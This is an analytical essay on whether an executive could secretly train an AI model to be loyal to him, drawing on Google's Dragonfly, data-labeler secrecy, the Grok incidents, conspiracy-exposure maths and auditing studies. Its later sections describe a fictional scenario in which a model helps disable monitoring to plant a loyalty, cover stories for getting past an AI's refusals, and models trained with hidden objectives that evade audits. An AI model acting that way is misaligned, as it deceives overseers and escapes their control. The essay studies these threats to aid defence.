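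A few Google executives, including chief executive Sundar Pichai, began planning the company's secret China project in 2016, and engineers joined early the next year. The Intercept's *Google Shut Out Privacy and Security Teams From Secret China Project* (2018) reports that Google briefed only a few hundred of its 88,000 employees on the project. Pichai told Congress in December 2018 that "over 100 people" had worked on it at one point, while people from the project told The Intercept (2018) that the number was closer to 300, or about one employee in 300.

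Google restricted information about Dragonfly much as Groves had about his project. Leaders often discussed Dragonfly only aloud and took no notes at high-level meetings. Managers warned some of the staff that they could lose their jobs for mentioning it to colleagues outside the project. Yonatan Zunger, a senior engineer who worked on Dragonfly for several months, said that managers discouraged its teams from talking to each other, even about technical problems, except through the team of Scott Beaumont, Google's head of operations in China. Google normally let people on a confidential project talk freely among themselves, and Zunger thought the restrictions on Dragonfly were meant to prevent objections.

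Legal, privacy and security staff review every new Google product before launch. Zunger was responsible for writing the privacy review for Dragonfly. The privacy and security teams, six to eight people in total, planned to check, for example, whether Chinese users would have control over their own data. According to Zunger, Beaumont responded, "I don't know if I want you asking those questions."

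The reviewers wrote more than a dozen pages anyway, warning that Google would have to operate as part of the Chinese government's surveillance system. Zunger meant to present the report to senior leaders, but the meeting was repeatedly postponed. It took place in June 2017 without anyone telling him or the security team. Three other people from the project backed up his account of how Beaumont treated the reviewers. Beaumont did not reply to the reporters, and Google declined to answer their questions.

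Even people inside the project could not check everything they were told about it. Beaumont told them that Sergey Brin, a Google cofounder who had once pushed the company to leave China over censorship, now wanted to return. But they were not allowed to discuss this with Brin or other senior leaders. Brin said in August 2018 that he had known nothing about Dragonfly until the press exposed it, and two people on the project suspected that Beaumont had misrepresented his views. If so, these engineers knew what they were building but had been misled about who wanted it. The KGB had similarly deceived informed scientists at Biopreparat about the reason for their work.

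The secret lasted more than 18 months, until *Google Plans to Launch Censored Search Engine in China, Leaked Documents Reveal* (Gallagher, 2018) made it public on August 1. By the witness formula, 300 informed people have an even chance of keeping a secret only if each has about a 1-in-430 chance of exposing it. Fortune (2019) reported that many employees first read about Dragonfly in the news, and hundreds signed an open letter against it. Pichai later publicly called the project an experiment. Staff who had been ordered to get it ready for launch by early 2019 knew this was misleading, and one of them told a reporter so.

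Google's privacy staff may have done the most to stop Dragonfly. Dragonfly's engineers had been studying searches from 265.com, a Chinese web directory that Google owned, to learn what people in China looked for and which results the censors would block. Google's rules required a privacy review of such work, but the privacy team learned of it from the press. Its members confronted the executives in charge, and Google stopped the engineers from using the data. Searches by Chinese speakers in other countries were a poor substitute. The Intercept's *Google’s Secret China Project “Effectively Ended” After Internal Confrontation* (2018) cites two people familiar with the plans who said the dispute had in effect ended work on Dragonfly. Google moved several groups of engineers to other projects, and by July 2019 it had terminated Dragonfly.

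The protests, criticism from senators and slow negotiations with Beijing also counted against the project, so nobody can say how much the privacy complaint contributed. But excluding the reviewers had given them an unusually strong complaint, because they only had to persuade people that someone had skipped a required step, not that censorship was wrong. An AI company that hid a training dataset from its safety or legal staff would run the same risk if it required their review and they found out.

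### What data workers know today

Labeling firms still operate much as Figure Eight did. *The Secret Life of Data Labelers*, an older summary, describes employers assigning work without identifying the client, the application or its function. More recently, Tech Policy Press found that platforms very commonly omit the final client and identify a project only by a nickname or a brief description. Workers often have to sign a non-disclosure agreement when they accept a task. Nobody has counted the people working under these conditions, but Appen, a large data company, says it has a workforce of a million.

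A code name alone hides very little. A South African worker for the platform Mindrift mentioned a project called "Elephant" to the Pulitzer Center. The name means nothing to an outsider, but people working under such a name may know exactly what they are doing. OpenAI's Project Lily raters know that they are rating ChatGPT, and Cox was able to see their Slack channels and guides. Freelancers on Project Stagecraft, at the labeling company Handshake AI, earn at least $50 an hour writing material that teaches ChatGPT about occupations from animal husbandry to commercial flying. One of them told Business Insider (2026) that they all knew they were basically training AI to replace them.

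Appen's workers knew far less. Pulitzer Center's *Gig Workers in Africa Have Been Helping the US Military* (2026), an investigation by the Bureau of Investigative Journalism, found $17 million in contracts that US military agencies awarded to Appen between 2005 and 2020. Some of the work involved Somali, and Appen looked for speakers in Kenya. A man the reporters call Ismail transcribed Somali recordings while living in the Kakuma refugee camp. He might hear two minutes of someone in a market, then someone else worrying about security in a city. The platform didn't even give the project manager's name. Ismail and his friends used to ask each other what the work was about, but they never worked it out.

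He was more curious than the imaginary contractor who takes whatever the dashboard offers, but he had no basis for suspicion. The managers often knew little more. All nine former managers the reporters interviewed said that Appen closely guarded the details of its military projects. One, who ran teams of Somali workers, knew that some clients were military and thought the work was mostly peaceful. But on one project he felt he was "part of a war somewhere" and could not get any further answers.

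The reporters could not link Ismail's recordings to any particular contract. When they asked the US military for records, one unit sent 720 completely blacked-out pages. *Done Data Work?* (Kauffman, 2026) went beyond the evidence when it said the investigation had revealed countless workers unknowingly serving the US military. The contracts prove that Appen sold language data to the military and that it had told none of its workers their data might be sold this way. The same bureau made a firmer connection in 2024. According to GIJN's *Tips to Investigate AI Labor Abuses in the Global South*, the bureau found that people in East Africa and South Asia had uploaded photos and drawn rectangles around figures in security-camera footage, and that Russia had used the resulting facial recognition systems to suppress dissent.

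Some recruiters also mislead applicants about the work. BehanBox reports that people apply for "customer service" jobs and learn only after signing a contract and finishing their training that they will be removing posts from internet feeds, some of them graphic or violent. The cover story has to last only until the new employee signs. The National Student Association likewise had officers take an oath before telling them the truth about the CIA.

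Non-disclosure agreements discourage people from talking about the work. *How NDAs Became the AI Industry’s Tool for Surveillance and Silence* (Shivakumar and Bhattacharjee, 2025) reports that 75 of 105 data labelers and content moderators in Colombia, and 68 of 110 in Kenya, refused to be interviewed about their working conditions. Union leaders and organizers blamed the agreements. People turn down interviews for other reasons too, and someone who won't discuss her pay with a researcher might still report a project that alarmed her. Even so, the fear seems real. One young Kenyan labeler said he could not tell his family about his work. The agreements have not stopped leaks, because a reporter needs only one or two sources among thousands of workers.

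A rater can also miss a strange instruction because ordinary instructions are chaotic. In the survey by CWA and TechEquity, a fact-checker in Florida complained of guidance that seemed thrown together and was revised three or four times in a row. Another worker had labeled satellite images and still wondered what they were for. The people in the survey chose to take part, so they may be unhappier than most, but other reports describe similar pressure. *The Guardian Did the Right Thing (and I'm Even Mentioned in It)* (Casilli, 2025) reproduces an account of a rater for Google whose time for each task fell from 30 minutes to 15, although she had to read, check and rate about 500 words. If many of her tasks had concerned the same person, she would have had little time to ask why.

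### What brand-safety work consists of

A company can be open about training a chatbot not to embarrass it. In January 2024 a customer of the British delivery firm DPD got its chatbot to swear and to write a poem about how useless the company was, and DPD switched off the AI part of the service. Companies collect brand-safety data to prevent such incidents. OpenAI's published model specification lists protecting the company from legal and reputational harm among its goals. One of the October 2025 version's examples of mistakes a model might make is sharing inaccurate, damaging information about a person that social media may then amplify (OpenAI, 2025). Raters therefore have an ordinary reason to score answers about named people.

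A typical brand-safety item might concern a hotel's chatbot. A guest who has read a review mentioning bedbugs asks whether it is true. The chatbot could reply that the reviewer is lying, or it could reply that it can't confirm one guest's report and explain how to reach the front desk and ask for an inspection. A rater following brand-safety instructions would prefer the second answer, because the first insults a customer and may well be false. Similar items could deal with swearing, refunds that the hotel never promised, or jokes about accidents.

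The difficult items are those where a true answer would embarrass the company. Anthropic addressed this in the constitution it published in January 2026, which describes the character and values it wants its model Claude to have. It says Claude should consider the legal, financial and reputational harm that its own conduct could do to Anthropic, but should otherwise give the company's interests no special weight. If Claude would help a journalist with a critical article about another firm, it should help just as much with one about Anthropic. An auditor can test a model against that rule. If the instructions only told raters to protect the brand, raters would have to guess whether accurate criticism counts as damage, and because they want to keep their jobs, they would probably guess that it does.

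### How companies measure neutrality

Neutrality work tries to make a model treat political sides alike, and much of it consists of comparison. Anthropic's *Measuring Political Bias in Claude* (November 2025) describes a test with 1,350 pairs of requests on 150 topics. A pair might ask for a short argument that a city should raise its minimum wage and another that it should not. The model fails if it writes three paragraphs with figures for one side but two vague sentences and a warning for the other, even though each answer might look acceptable on its own. The test also records whether the model acknowledges opposing views and how often it refuses to answer.

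OpenAI scores answers one at a time. For *Defining and Evaluating Political Bias in LLMs* (October 2025), its researchers wrote about 500 questions on 100 topics, with versions of each that ranged from strongly liberal to strongly conservative in wording. They looked for five faults in the answers:

- stating a political opinion as the model's own
- covering only one side of a question that has several
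- repeating and strengthening the user's slant
- dismissing the user's point of view
- refusing to answer without a good reason

OpenAI estimated that fewer than 0.01 percent of ChatGPT's real answers showed any sign of political bias. The share was bound to be small because most people don't ask it about politics. ChatGPT received about 2.5 billion prompts a day in mid-2025, so the estimate still allows for up to 250,000 such answers a day.

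Both companies used AI models as graders. Anthropic also trains Claude to be even-handed by rewarding answers that fit a written list of character traits, one of which is to answer so that nobody could identify Claude as either conservative or liberal. People still have to write the traits, questions and grading instructions, but a small team can do that, so this kind of neutrality project needs far fewer contributors than the imaginary one with a thousand raters.

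President Trump's order of July 2025 also gives federal agencies a definition to apply. It requires truthful answers, and its neutrality test bars developers from intentionally building partisan or ideological judgments into a model's answers unless the user asks for them or can readily see them. In December 2025 the White House budget office told agencies how to write these requirements into their contracts and what documents to request from sellers. The order's own neutrality is open to dispute, because it names diversity, equity and inclusion as an example of the dogmas it opposes.

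The rule resembles the definition of a secret loyalty because it also depends on intent and disclosure. A developer would clearly break the rule by deliberately and secretly slanting answers toward one party, but might not break it by protecting its chief executive's reputation, since a flattering account of someone's business record is hardly a partisan judgment.

The companies' tests have a similar gap. Grok 4 scored 96 percent for even-handedness in Anthropic's comparison, and the two Claude models scored 95 and 94. Four months earlier, users had caught Grok 4 looking up Elon Musk's opinions before it answered. Both results can be true because the test compared how a model treats the political left and right, not how it treats Musk and other executives.

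### xAI's tutors and the Grok incidents

xAI told its tutors, who rate and write answers for Grok, to look out for "woke ideology" and "cancel culture," according to training documents that Business Insider described in early 2025. The company also wanted Grok to avoid bringing up subjects such as racism unless the user did. One worker said that they seemed to be training "the MAGA version of ChatGPT." That worker understood the purpose, or thought so, because raters can't mark down "woke" answers without being told what the company means by the word.

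Grok's answers embarrassed xAI several times that year, first in February, when Grok blocked results about Musk and Trump. A user who had asked it who spread the most misinformation found the instruction to do this in the reasoning Grok displays before its answer. Igor Babuschkin, an xAI cofounder, blamed an employee for the instruction. He said that Musk had nothing to do with it and that xAI had removed it as soon as people pointed it out. He added that the company deliberately left its prompts unprotected so that users could see what it asked Grok to do.

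On May 14 Grok began inserting claims about "white genocide" in South Africa into its replies on X, Musk's social network, even when people had asked about unrelated topics such as baseball. Musk, who grew up in South Africa, had often made similar claims. Users noticed within hours. The next day xAI blamed an "unauthorized modification" to the prompt, made at about 3:15 a.m. California time by someone who had bypassed the company's review process. It promised to publish Grok's prompts, to stop employees from changing them without review and to have a team monitor the answers around the clock. By xAI's account, this was the second time in three months that an employee had changed Grok without permission.

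The Musk searches became known just after xAI released Grok 4 on July 9. People who asked the new model which side it supported in the Israeli-Palestinian conflict could see it searching X for Musk's posts. Simon Willison, a programmer who reproduced the behavior, found no instruction for it in the prompt. He suspected that the model was using the information that xAI had built it and that Musk owned xAI. xAI gave a similar explanation a few days later. The company said that when someone asked for Grok's opinion, the model reasoned that an AI has no opinions, then looked for what xAI or Musk had said to align itself with the company. xAI changed the prompt to prevent this.

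In November, Grok's answers became absurdly flattering to Musk, and one rated him fitter overall than the basketball player LeBron James. Musk said users had manipulated Grok with adversarial prompts. Some of the posted questions looked neutral, so manipulation may not explain every case, but nobody has shown that xAI wanted the flattery.

Outsiders caught all four problems within hours or days. Grok answers many questions in public, where thousands of people can compare its replies, and it displays its searches and some of its reasoning. The answers were also ridiculous enough that people shared them. A slant as small as the one in the Princeton audit would probably not have attracted this attention.

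These incidents do not establish a secret loyalty. The February instruction comes closest, because it protected two named people and users had to discover it, but xAI made little effort to hide it and says that one employee added it without approval. Most of the explanations depend on xAI's statements. Users could read the February instruction, and Willison could confirm that the July prompt did not mention Musk's views, but outsiders could not check who changed the prompt in May or whether a manager had asked for the change. xAI could presumably answer both questions from its records, but it published the time of the change without naming the person who made it.

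## Whether loyalty training could pass as routine work, 2025–2026

As far as anyone outside xAI knows, the Grok incidents did not require deceiving any raters. Training a deliberate, lasting loyalty into a model's weights would take more work than editing a prompt. No company is publicly confirmed to have done this, so people who study the danger rely on forecasts, invented scenarios and a few calculations. They disagree about how many employees an executive would need and how soon AI could replace those employees. The answers affect how much a pretext such as "brand safety" or "neutrality" would help the executive.

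### Who would have to take part

In April 2025 Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, writing for Forethought, warned that leaders of AI projects were the people most likely to build secretly loyal AI. Their main concern was that such AI could enable coups. Even dictators have always needed soldiers, officials and technicians, who can refuse orders, but a leader with AI that can do those jobs needs fewer people's consent. If the AI is secretly loyal to that leader, governments and armies may adopt it before anyone has a reason to object. This would require AI far more capable than the models of early 2025.

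An executive who tried to secretly train a model to be loyal to them would have needed help from particular staff at that time. In an August 2025 podcast interview, AXRP's *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, Davidson pointed to the post-training team, which gives a model its personality and could add a last stage of training without reporting it. The executive would also want help from the team that tests models for unintended goals. But Davidson said the post-training team might succeed without the testers' help if it could read their code and teach the model to pass the tests.

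Compartmentalization therefore works partly against the executive. Separating trainers from testers helps him by keeping each group from seeing the whole project, but it also keeps his accomplices from learning what the tests contain, which is why Davidson recommended it. The executive would want most of his staff to see very little and a few to see almost everything, but colleagues can notice who has unusual permissions.

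Davidson still thought a company would find it very hard to get away with secret loyalty training in 2025. Models behaved too erratically for anyone to control a subtle loyalty well. The training data would leave records that the plotters might not be able to delete, and employees might run their own tests. Someone with a stored copy of the model might find the loyalty five years later using a method invented after the training, so the plotters would have to act without knowing how good the tests would become. Davidson contrasted them with a president who openly demands obedient AI and so has no secret for anyone to discover.

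### What the two pretexts can explain

ANOM's cover story worked well because the stated job and the real one required nearly the same code. Investigators can judge "brand safety" and "neutrality" as cover stories in the same way, by separating the work the stated goal requires from the work needed only to instill a loyalty.

A rater could spend a day on a covert loyalty project and see nothing that an honest project would not contain. On honest projects, people collect questions about companies and public figures, compare answers and give hostile ones lower ratings. An executive who wanted a loyal model would need data on the same subjects. The executive's name could also turn up for ordinary reasons, since customers complain about executives and voters argue about them. An honest project might also be confidential, because a company doesn't want to advertise the embarrassing answers it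 is trying to prevent.

Loyalty training is easier to disguise as brand safety work than as neutrality work, because brand safety already involves some favoritism. A company can openly prefer that its chatbot not insult it. Neutrality means equal treatment, so any lasting favoritism contradicts the label, and an auditor can expose it by asking the same question with different executives' names.

Brand safety can't explain favor toward one person, however. It protects the company that offers the model and that company's customers. Suppose the board is investigating the chief executive. Protecting the brand doesn't require the model to take his side, since the directors represent the company at least as much as he does. Yet a secret loyalty would be most useful to him in this situation. Forethought suggests that AI in private companies should not help executives undermine oversight by the board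 or the shareholders. If an auditor tested models against that rule, one trained for brand safety should answer differently from one trained to be loyal to the executive.

Both pretexts also fail to explain effects that their goals do not need. Embarrassing answers harm a brand when people see them, but a company does not protect its brand by having the model quietly rank job applicants differently or overlook a flaw in code that no customer will read. If a supposed brand-safety dataset had such effects, somebody would have to give another reason for them. Concealment from testers is even harder to justify, because neither goal requires a model that behaves better in tests than in use or denies having had the training. A company that has trained its model not to swear, or to treat political parties alike, would normally be glad for an auditor to confirm it.

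Ordinary testing might also catch the difference if testers break their results down by subject. A model that distorts the truth to protect someone should make more mistakes about him than about comparable people, and it may refuse more questions about him. An overall average would probably hide this. Narrow training can also change a model in unrelated ways. Researchers found that some models trained to write insecure code without mentioning the flaws began to endorse violence in conversations unrelated to code. Such a side effect would lead testers to examine the recent training data, but it may not appear.

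Somebody must also check whether the loyalty training has worked. Evaluators who believe the project is meant to make the model neutral will treat any favoritism toward the executive over his rivals as a fault and try to fix it. Because he wants that favoritism to remain, he has to measure it privately, tell an evaluator the real aim, or invent a reason to leave it in place.

The raters might avoid these difficulties if someone decided only afterward which of their scores to use, since they could then do honest work under honest instructions. The cover story would be more convincing to them, but the engineers who assembled the data would also have to believe it. An engineer can count how many scores about each person were kept. No single rater could see whether the scores about one person were selected by a different rule, but an engineer who notices this can ask who chose the rule.

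Colleagues who don't know about the loyalty could also undo it by accident. Developers keep training their models after release, and a team working on something else might add data that weakens the loyalty. Nobody could ask them to stop without giving a reason. Feynman's computing group seems to have worked more slowly because its members didn't know what their work was for, but here the executive could lose the model's loyalty altogether.

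Some honest research is much closer to the covert task than either pretext is. Safety researchers train models with secret loyalties to learn how to detect such loyalties, and Forethought concedes that it would be hard to write rules that let AI systems help with this research but not with a real attempt. A reviewer may be unable to tell the purpose from the data, but she can still ask where the data went, because a research model should stay in the laboratory and nobody should use its training data in a product.

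### Grimes's formula for the life of a conspiracy

The witness formula given earlier estimates whether a secret survives but leaves out time. David Robert Grimes derived a formula that includes it in *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs* (2016). He wanted to show that large supposed hoaxes, such as a faked moon landing, would have come out long ago, and he assumed that one leak is enough to expose a conspiracy.

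Ross (2022), in *Can You Keep a Secret?*, sets out the derivation step by step. Let each conspirator have a probability *p* of exposing the secret in a given year. As in the witness formula, *N* people who act independently all keep it with probability (1 − *p*)^*N*, so the probability that at least one of them exposes it is

*φ* = 1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*

Grimes treats *φ* as the average number of exposures per year and uses the Poisson distribution, a standard description of rare, independent events. In that distribution, the chance of no exposure in *t* years is e^(−*φt*), so the chance that the conspiracy has failed by then is

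*L*(*t*) = 1 − e^(−*φt*)

This works if the number of conspirators stays the same. Grimes also applied it to groups that shrank as their members died, but he mistakenly treated the number of people left at the end of the period as the number throughout. Three days after publication, a reader, nmrqip (2016), pointed out in *Basic mathematical flaw in the methods section* that some of Grimes's curves showed the chance of past exposure falling over time. That is impossible, because a secret that has come out cannot become a secret again.

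Grimes (2016), in *Correction*, published that March, replaced the formula with one that adds up the changing rate over time:

*L*(*t*) = 1 − exp(−∫₀ᵗ *φ*(*s*) d*s*)

*φ*(*s*) is the rate at time *s*, calculated from the number of conspirators then. The correction matters for a scheme inside a company, where the number of informed people is more likely to grow than to stay constant. At Volkswagen, for example, engineers had to explain the software to a new supervisor when parts began to fail.

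Suppose six people know about a scheme in its first year, twelve in the second and eighteen in the third, and each has a 1 percent chance per year of exposing it. The yearly exposure rates are about 0.059, 0.114 and 0.165, which add up to 0.338, so the chance of exposure within three years is about 29 percent. The uncorrected formula counts eighteen people in every year and gives 39 percent.

The corrected formula still can't give more than a 63 percent chance of exposure in the first year, even for a million conspirators, because *φ* is a probability and cannot exceed 1. For the same reason, it needs at least three years to reach 95 percent. Grimes calculated that a moon-landing hoax with 411,000 participants would reach that level in 3.68 years, and that a suppressed cancer cure with 714,000 would do so in 3.17. The two times are close mainly because both are near the three-year minimum.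 Grimes (2021), in *Medical disinformation and the unviable nature of COVID-19 conspiracy theories*, used an expanded model. By Ross's account, it gives a large COVID-19 hoax a 95 percent chance of exposure within 40 weeks, which the 2016 formula could not have produced.

### Whom Grimes counted

A calculation of this kind depends heavily on *p*. Grimes estimated it from three secrets that came out, by assuming that each had at least an even chance of exposure by the time it happened:

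| Secret | People counted | Years until exposure | Estimated yearly *p* |
|---|---|---|---|
| NSA's PRISM program | 30,000 | 6 | about 1 in 244,000 |
| Tuskegee syphilis study | 6,700 | 25 | about 1 in 238,000 |
| Flawed FBI forensic science | 500 | 6 | about 1 in 4,100 |

In the Tuskegee study, the US Public Health Service watched Black men with syphilis go untreated for decades, even after penicillin became available. The FBI case concerned unsound laboratory methods that had helped to convict people. Another commenter on the paper objected that three cases were too few to give a general value of *p*, especially when one estimate was more than 50 times the others.

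The counts are a larger problem for estimating how unwitting work affects secrecy, because most of the people counted probably knew nothing about the secret. The figure of 30,000 is the NSA's entire staff, and 6,700 is a modern count of officers in the whole Public Health Service. Grimes acknowledged this and said that only those with adequate knowledge of a deception should count. He deliberately used the high totals because spreading one exposure over more people makes each of them seem less likely to leak, which favors the conspirators in his calculations.

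That was reasonable for his purpose, but it makes his *p* an average over people who knew the secret and people who had never heard of it. Counting only the 28 agents who worked on microscopic hair analysis, instead of 500 staff, raises the FBI estimate from about 0.02 percent a year to 0.44 percent. But Frederic Whitehurst, who exposed the scandal, had complained about much more than hair analysis, so 28 may be too low.

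When Grimes applied the formula to the moon landing, he also counted everyone who worked for NASA at its peak. As Ross notes, he did not consider that a plot might be limited to a small group within an organization, and the argument cannot rule out a small conspiracy that never needs to recruit anyone else. At Grimes's lowest estimate of the leak rate, about 2,500 people could keep a secret for five years with no more than a 5 percent risk of exposure, but at 1 percent per person per year, only one person could.

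Hagen (2022), in *Do Conspiracies Tend to Fail?*, adds an objection that bears on unwitting staff. Developing a point by an earlier critic, M. R. X. Dentith, Hagen observes that none of the three secrets was exposed by a conspirator. Whitehurst had not taken part in the fraud he reported. Edward Snowden learned of the NSA's surveillance programs through his work, and Peter Buxtun, who exposed the Tuskegee study, was a worried Public Health Service employee. All three worked inside the institution and were in a position to find out. Hagen thinks the number of people in that position matters more than the size of the institution, but that nobody can measure that number well enough for a study like Grimes's to work.

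A single report is also often not enough. Mark Klein, an AT&T technician, alleged in 2006 that the company was giving the NSA access to vast amounts of data, and two NSA employees, Thomas Drake and Bill Binney, also revealed relevant information. Snowden's disclosures had a far greater effect because he had documents. Buxtun tried several times before he succeeded, and a group that included another Public Health Service employee, Bill Jenkins, wrote to two national newspapers about the study without result. A rater who told a reporter that her "neutrality" tasks seemed odd would have even less evidence.

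### An invented company of 200 people

Consider a company in which 200 people work on a model that secretly favors the chief executive. The rates here are assumptions, since nobody has measured them for such a scheme. Let every informed person have a 1 percent chance each year of reporting it in a way that exposes it. If all 200 are informed, the chance that at least one does so within a year is

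1 − 0.99^200 ≈ 87 percent

Now suppose that the executive tells only six people and that the other 194 have no chance of discovering the purpose. The risk falls to about 6 percent. But the 194 are not blind, and some of them handle the data every day. If each has a 0.5 percent chance of working out the purpose and reporting it, the calculation becomes

1 − 0.99^6 × 0.995^194 ≈ 64 percent

| Who knows | Exposure within one year | Within three years | One year by Grimes's formula |
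|---|---|---|---|
| All 200 informed | 87% | over 99% | 58% |
| 6 informed, 194 unable to find out | 6% | 17% | 6% |
| 6 informed, 194 who might find out | 64% | 95% | 47% |

Grimes's formula gives lower figures than the direct calculation for the large groups because it has a ceiling. The two agree when few people can expose the secret, which is the situation the executive wants.

As in the earlier example with a thousand raters, keeping people unaware reduces the risk of exposure, but most of the remaining risk comes from the people who don't know about the scheme. For them to add no more risk in total than the six informed people do, each could have at most about a 1 in 3,200 chance of exposing it in a given year. A company can't simply choose that number, because it depends on how well the cover story fits the work. The fit is worst for people who can see the assembled data or the test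 results.

Like the witness formula, the calculation assumes that people act independently, which is doubtful. The result changes a great deal if the 194 all believe the cover story or all stop believing it at once. Suppose there is a 5 percent chance that something discredits the story during the year, that each of them then has a 10 percent chance of reporting the scheme, and that otherwise none of them suspects anything. The average person still has a 0.5 percent chance of exposing the scheme, but the total risk, including the six informed people, is only about 11 percent, because in most years none of the 194 suspects anything.

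Contact between people can instead raise the risk, because a rater with a vague suspicion and an engineer who has noticed odd data may together know enough to make a report. An auditor should therefore not treat 64 percent as a forecast, but the example helps show which assumptions make the scheme look safe. A planner who counts only the six informed people will estimate the risk at 6 percent, which may be too low by a factor of ten.

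### If AI does the work

The executive would avoid most of this risk if the work did not involve 194 colleagues. Some people who study secret loyalties expect an attacker to wait until AI systems can do AI research themselves, because training a reliable loyalty may be too difficult for one person without such help. The attacker would also gain more by waiting, because a secretly loyal AI that trained its own successors could pass the loyalty on to them.

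*Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026), a report from Apollo Research, collected what the companies had disclosed about their use of AI agents. Agents were writing more than 90 percent of the code that Anthropic added to its systems. The share of Anthropic's research and development work that agents led had risen from under 1 percent in February to 26 percent in August. OpenAI's research organization was using 5.7 workdays of agent effort for each human workday. Agents also generated and filtered training data and supplied some of the rewards in post-training, work that human raters might otherwise have done. In April 2025, Forethought had considered a secret loyalty very hard to insert because of the technical work involved. By late 2026, that work therefore needed far fewer people.

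An AI agent does not resign or talk to reporters as an employee might. Companies can record what it does, but people read very few of these records. At Anthropic, automated monitors flagged roughly 100,000 transcripts a week as possibly harmful, and people reviewed about 50 of them. Pistillo and colleagues calculate that people saw at most about one in a million of all transcripts. Investigators could find strong evidence in such logs once they had a reason to search, but the logs alone would be unlikely to alert anyone to a problem.

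An executive might still need a cover story to get past an AI system's own rules. Forethought recommends training AI systems to refuse to help insert secret loyalties, but an executive could try to get around a refusal by giving the system a false reason for the work, as he would with an employee. The system might have less context than an engineer who knew the company and could ask a colleague whether the reason made sense.

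*How an AI company CEO could quietly take over the world*, a scenario by the forecasting group AI Futures Project, imagines how few people might be involved in training a secret loyalty. It is set in 2027 at a fictional company called OpenBrain, whose chief executive fears that the government will take control of the company. He lacks the skill to train a secret loyalty himself and does not dare to ask his engineers. But AI already does most of the company's research, and he has a version that refuses nothing, and their conversations are not logged. It tells him that copies of itself could do the job if he got them access to certain databases and computers and if someone temporarily disabled some of the monitoring.

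He already has many of the permissions he needs. To get the rest, he tells a few compliant employees on the security and alignment teams that he is running a confidential investigation into insider threats. The story is believable because the company recently discovered Chinese spies. The copies then train the company's models on a corrupted dataset, and the next model appears to follow its published rules while serving him.

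Unlike "neutrality", this pretext explains the secrecy itself. The employees know they are helping with something confidential, and they think they know what it is. Officials at Oak Ridge similarly told some workers a false account of the process in confidence. The story also gives the employees a reason not to check with colleagues, any of whom might be a suspect. Each employee has to believe it only long enough to grant one permission, whereas a rater might have to believe the neutrality story for a year.

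A search for a spy could explain a request to read other people's files, but not a request to switch off monitoring, because an investigator normally wants more logging. It also doesn't explain why only the chief executive would know about the investigation. A security employee could ask who else had approved it and when the monitoring would resume.

In the earlier example, suppose four employees grant the access and each has a 5 percent chance of reporting it within a year, ten times the rate assumed for the 194. The chance that at least one of the four reports it is about 19 percent, compared with 62 percent for the 194. Each of the four poses a much greater risk to the executive than a rater does, but the executive is still safer because there are so few of them.

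AI Futures Project also considers whether accomplices would help him. Informed allies in senior posts could disable more safeguards, and every employee who joined the plot would be one fewer who might report it. But capable AI might make allies unnecessary. The scenario notes that many authoritarian rulers have relied on "pawns" who knew little of the overall plan.

He could also change the internal model specification so that it resolved vague conflicts between its rules in his favor, and publish a summary that left this out. The people training the model would then be following a written company rule, which might make them less suspicious. But many of them would have to read the specification, and a careful reader could compare it with the public summary. The scenario's writers suggest that those who noticed might be loyal to him or feel powerless to intervene, in which case he would be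 relying more on their silence than on their ignorance.

The scenario is an illustration and depends on strong assumptions. It requires that developers can give AI the goals they want but cannot reliably check what goals it has, a combination the writers admit is awkward. It also requires one company to have a commanding lead and a chief executive who wants power. The team's guesses for the chance that a chief executive uses AI to become dictator range from 2 to 20 percent, provided that AI does not take over first. An executive would have reason to hesitate, since a model that can hide its loyalty from auditors might be hiding something from him too.

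According to Pistillo and colleagues, people still set the broad direction of research and decided whether to release a model in 2026, though the companies expected AI to take over the whole process in 2027 or 2028. Until then, an executive would have fewer raters to deceive but would still need a cover story for the people who approve training runs and releases.

Those who expect attackers to wait also argue that a secret loyalty is easier to defend against than an AI that develops bad goals by accident. They give five reasons, some of which are weaker when the attacker runs the company.

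Defenders can rehearse the attack by training their own models to have a hidden loyalty and looking for traces that the training leaves. This may not expose a real attack, because the attacker may use a method that leaves different traces. The attacker also needs some way to check that the loyalty works, and defenders might discover the same check.

A person who directs AI systems to do the work has to tell them what he wants, so defenders could monitor those requests. That is probably easier than understanding everything the systems do. In the scenario, though, the executive uses a model that keeps no logs. The defense works only if the company's monitoring covers its most senior people.

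Different companies' models are unlikely to be loyal to the same person, so a customer could give several models the same task and investigate where they disagree. This becomes less useful if one company's models become far more capable than the rest, because weaker models may not be able to check a stronger one's work.

Catching an attacker can also stop him from trying again, whereas a bad goal that arose by accident may reappear in the next training run for the same reasons. A company can dismiss an engineer and lock him out of its systems. Removing a chief executive is harder, especially if he controls the board, and a hostile state can replace an agent who is caught.

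The last reason is that auditors can list the people a model might secretly serve and could test it for loyalty to each one. The list might have only the 25 or so executives and officials who are obvious candidates, or as many as 2,000 people if it included every insider with access to training. But *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (2026) found that auditors who could only question a model usually missed the loyalty even when they knew whom it served. Monitoring the training data, however, reliably identified the samples that had caused it.

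## What inspecting the data or the model reveals, 2025–2026

An employee who became suspicious of the imaginary neutrality project would probably start by looking at the work. Her job would determine what she could learn. A rater sees one item at a time, a data engineer may see the whole dataset and records of its sources, and an evaluator sees the trained model. Since 2025, researchers have trained hidden objectives into models and asked people or AI systems to find them. These experiments give some evidence of what each employee could discover.

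### Four teams and a hidden objective

The most detailed of these tests took place at Anthropic. *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Marks, Treutlein and colleagues, March 2025) describes how one group of researchers trained a version of Claude with a hidden objective and gave it to four teams of auditors who did not know the objective.

The objective concerned reward models, which predict which answers people will like. The altered Claude favored whatever it had learned reward models overrate, even when users would not want it. For example, it put chocolate in recipes where it did not belong and ended poems with verses about the task. It had 52 such habits and generally did not give the reason for them when asked. To succeed, a team had to identify the common cause and list more than 90 percent of the habits.

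| Team | Members | What they used | Hours until the key discovery | Total researcher-hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | Model's internals and training data | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 2 | 6 | Model's internals and training data | 11 | 31 |
| 3 | 4 | Model's answers and training data | 6 | 10 |
| 4 | 5 | Model's answers only | None in over 14 | Over 70 |

All three successful teams found invented documents discussing the reward models' supposed errors in the training data they received. These documents appeared in about 1 in 10,000 of the data's 4.5 million sequences of general text. Once a team had found one, it could find the model's other habits by searching the data or questioning the model.

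Someone reading the sequences at random would have had to read about 6,900 for an even chance of seeing a revealing one. The auditors also received some 70,000 example conversations, and more than half of the conversations prepared for that stage of training showed at least one of the odd habits. A reader might have wondered about the chocolate in one of these but would have found no explanation there.

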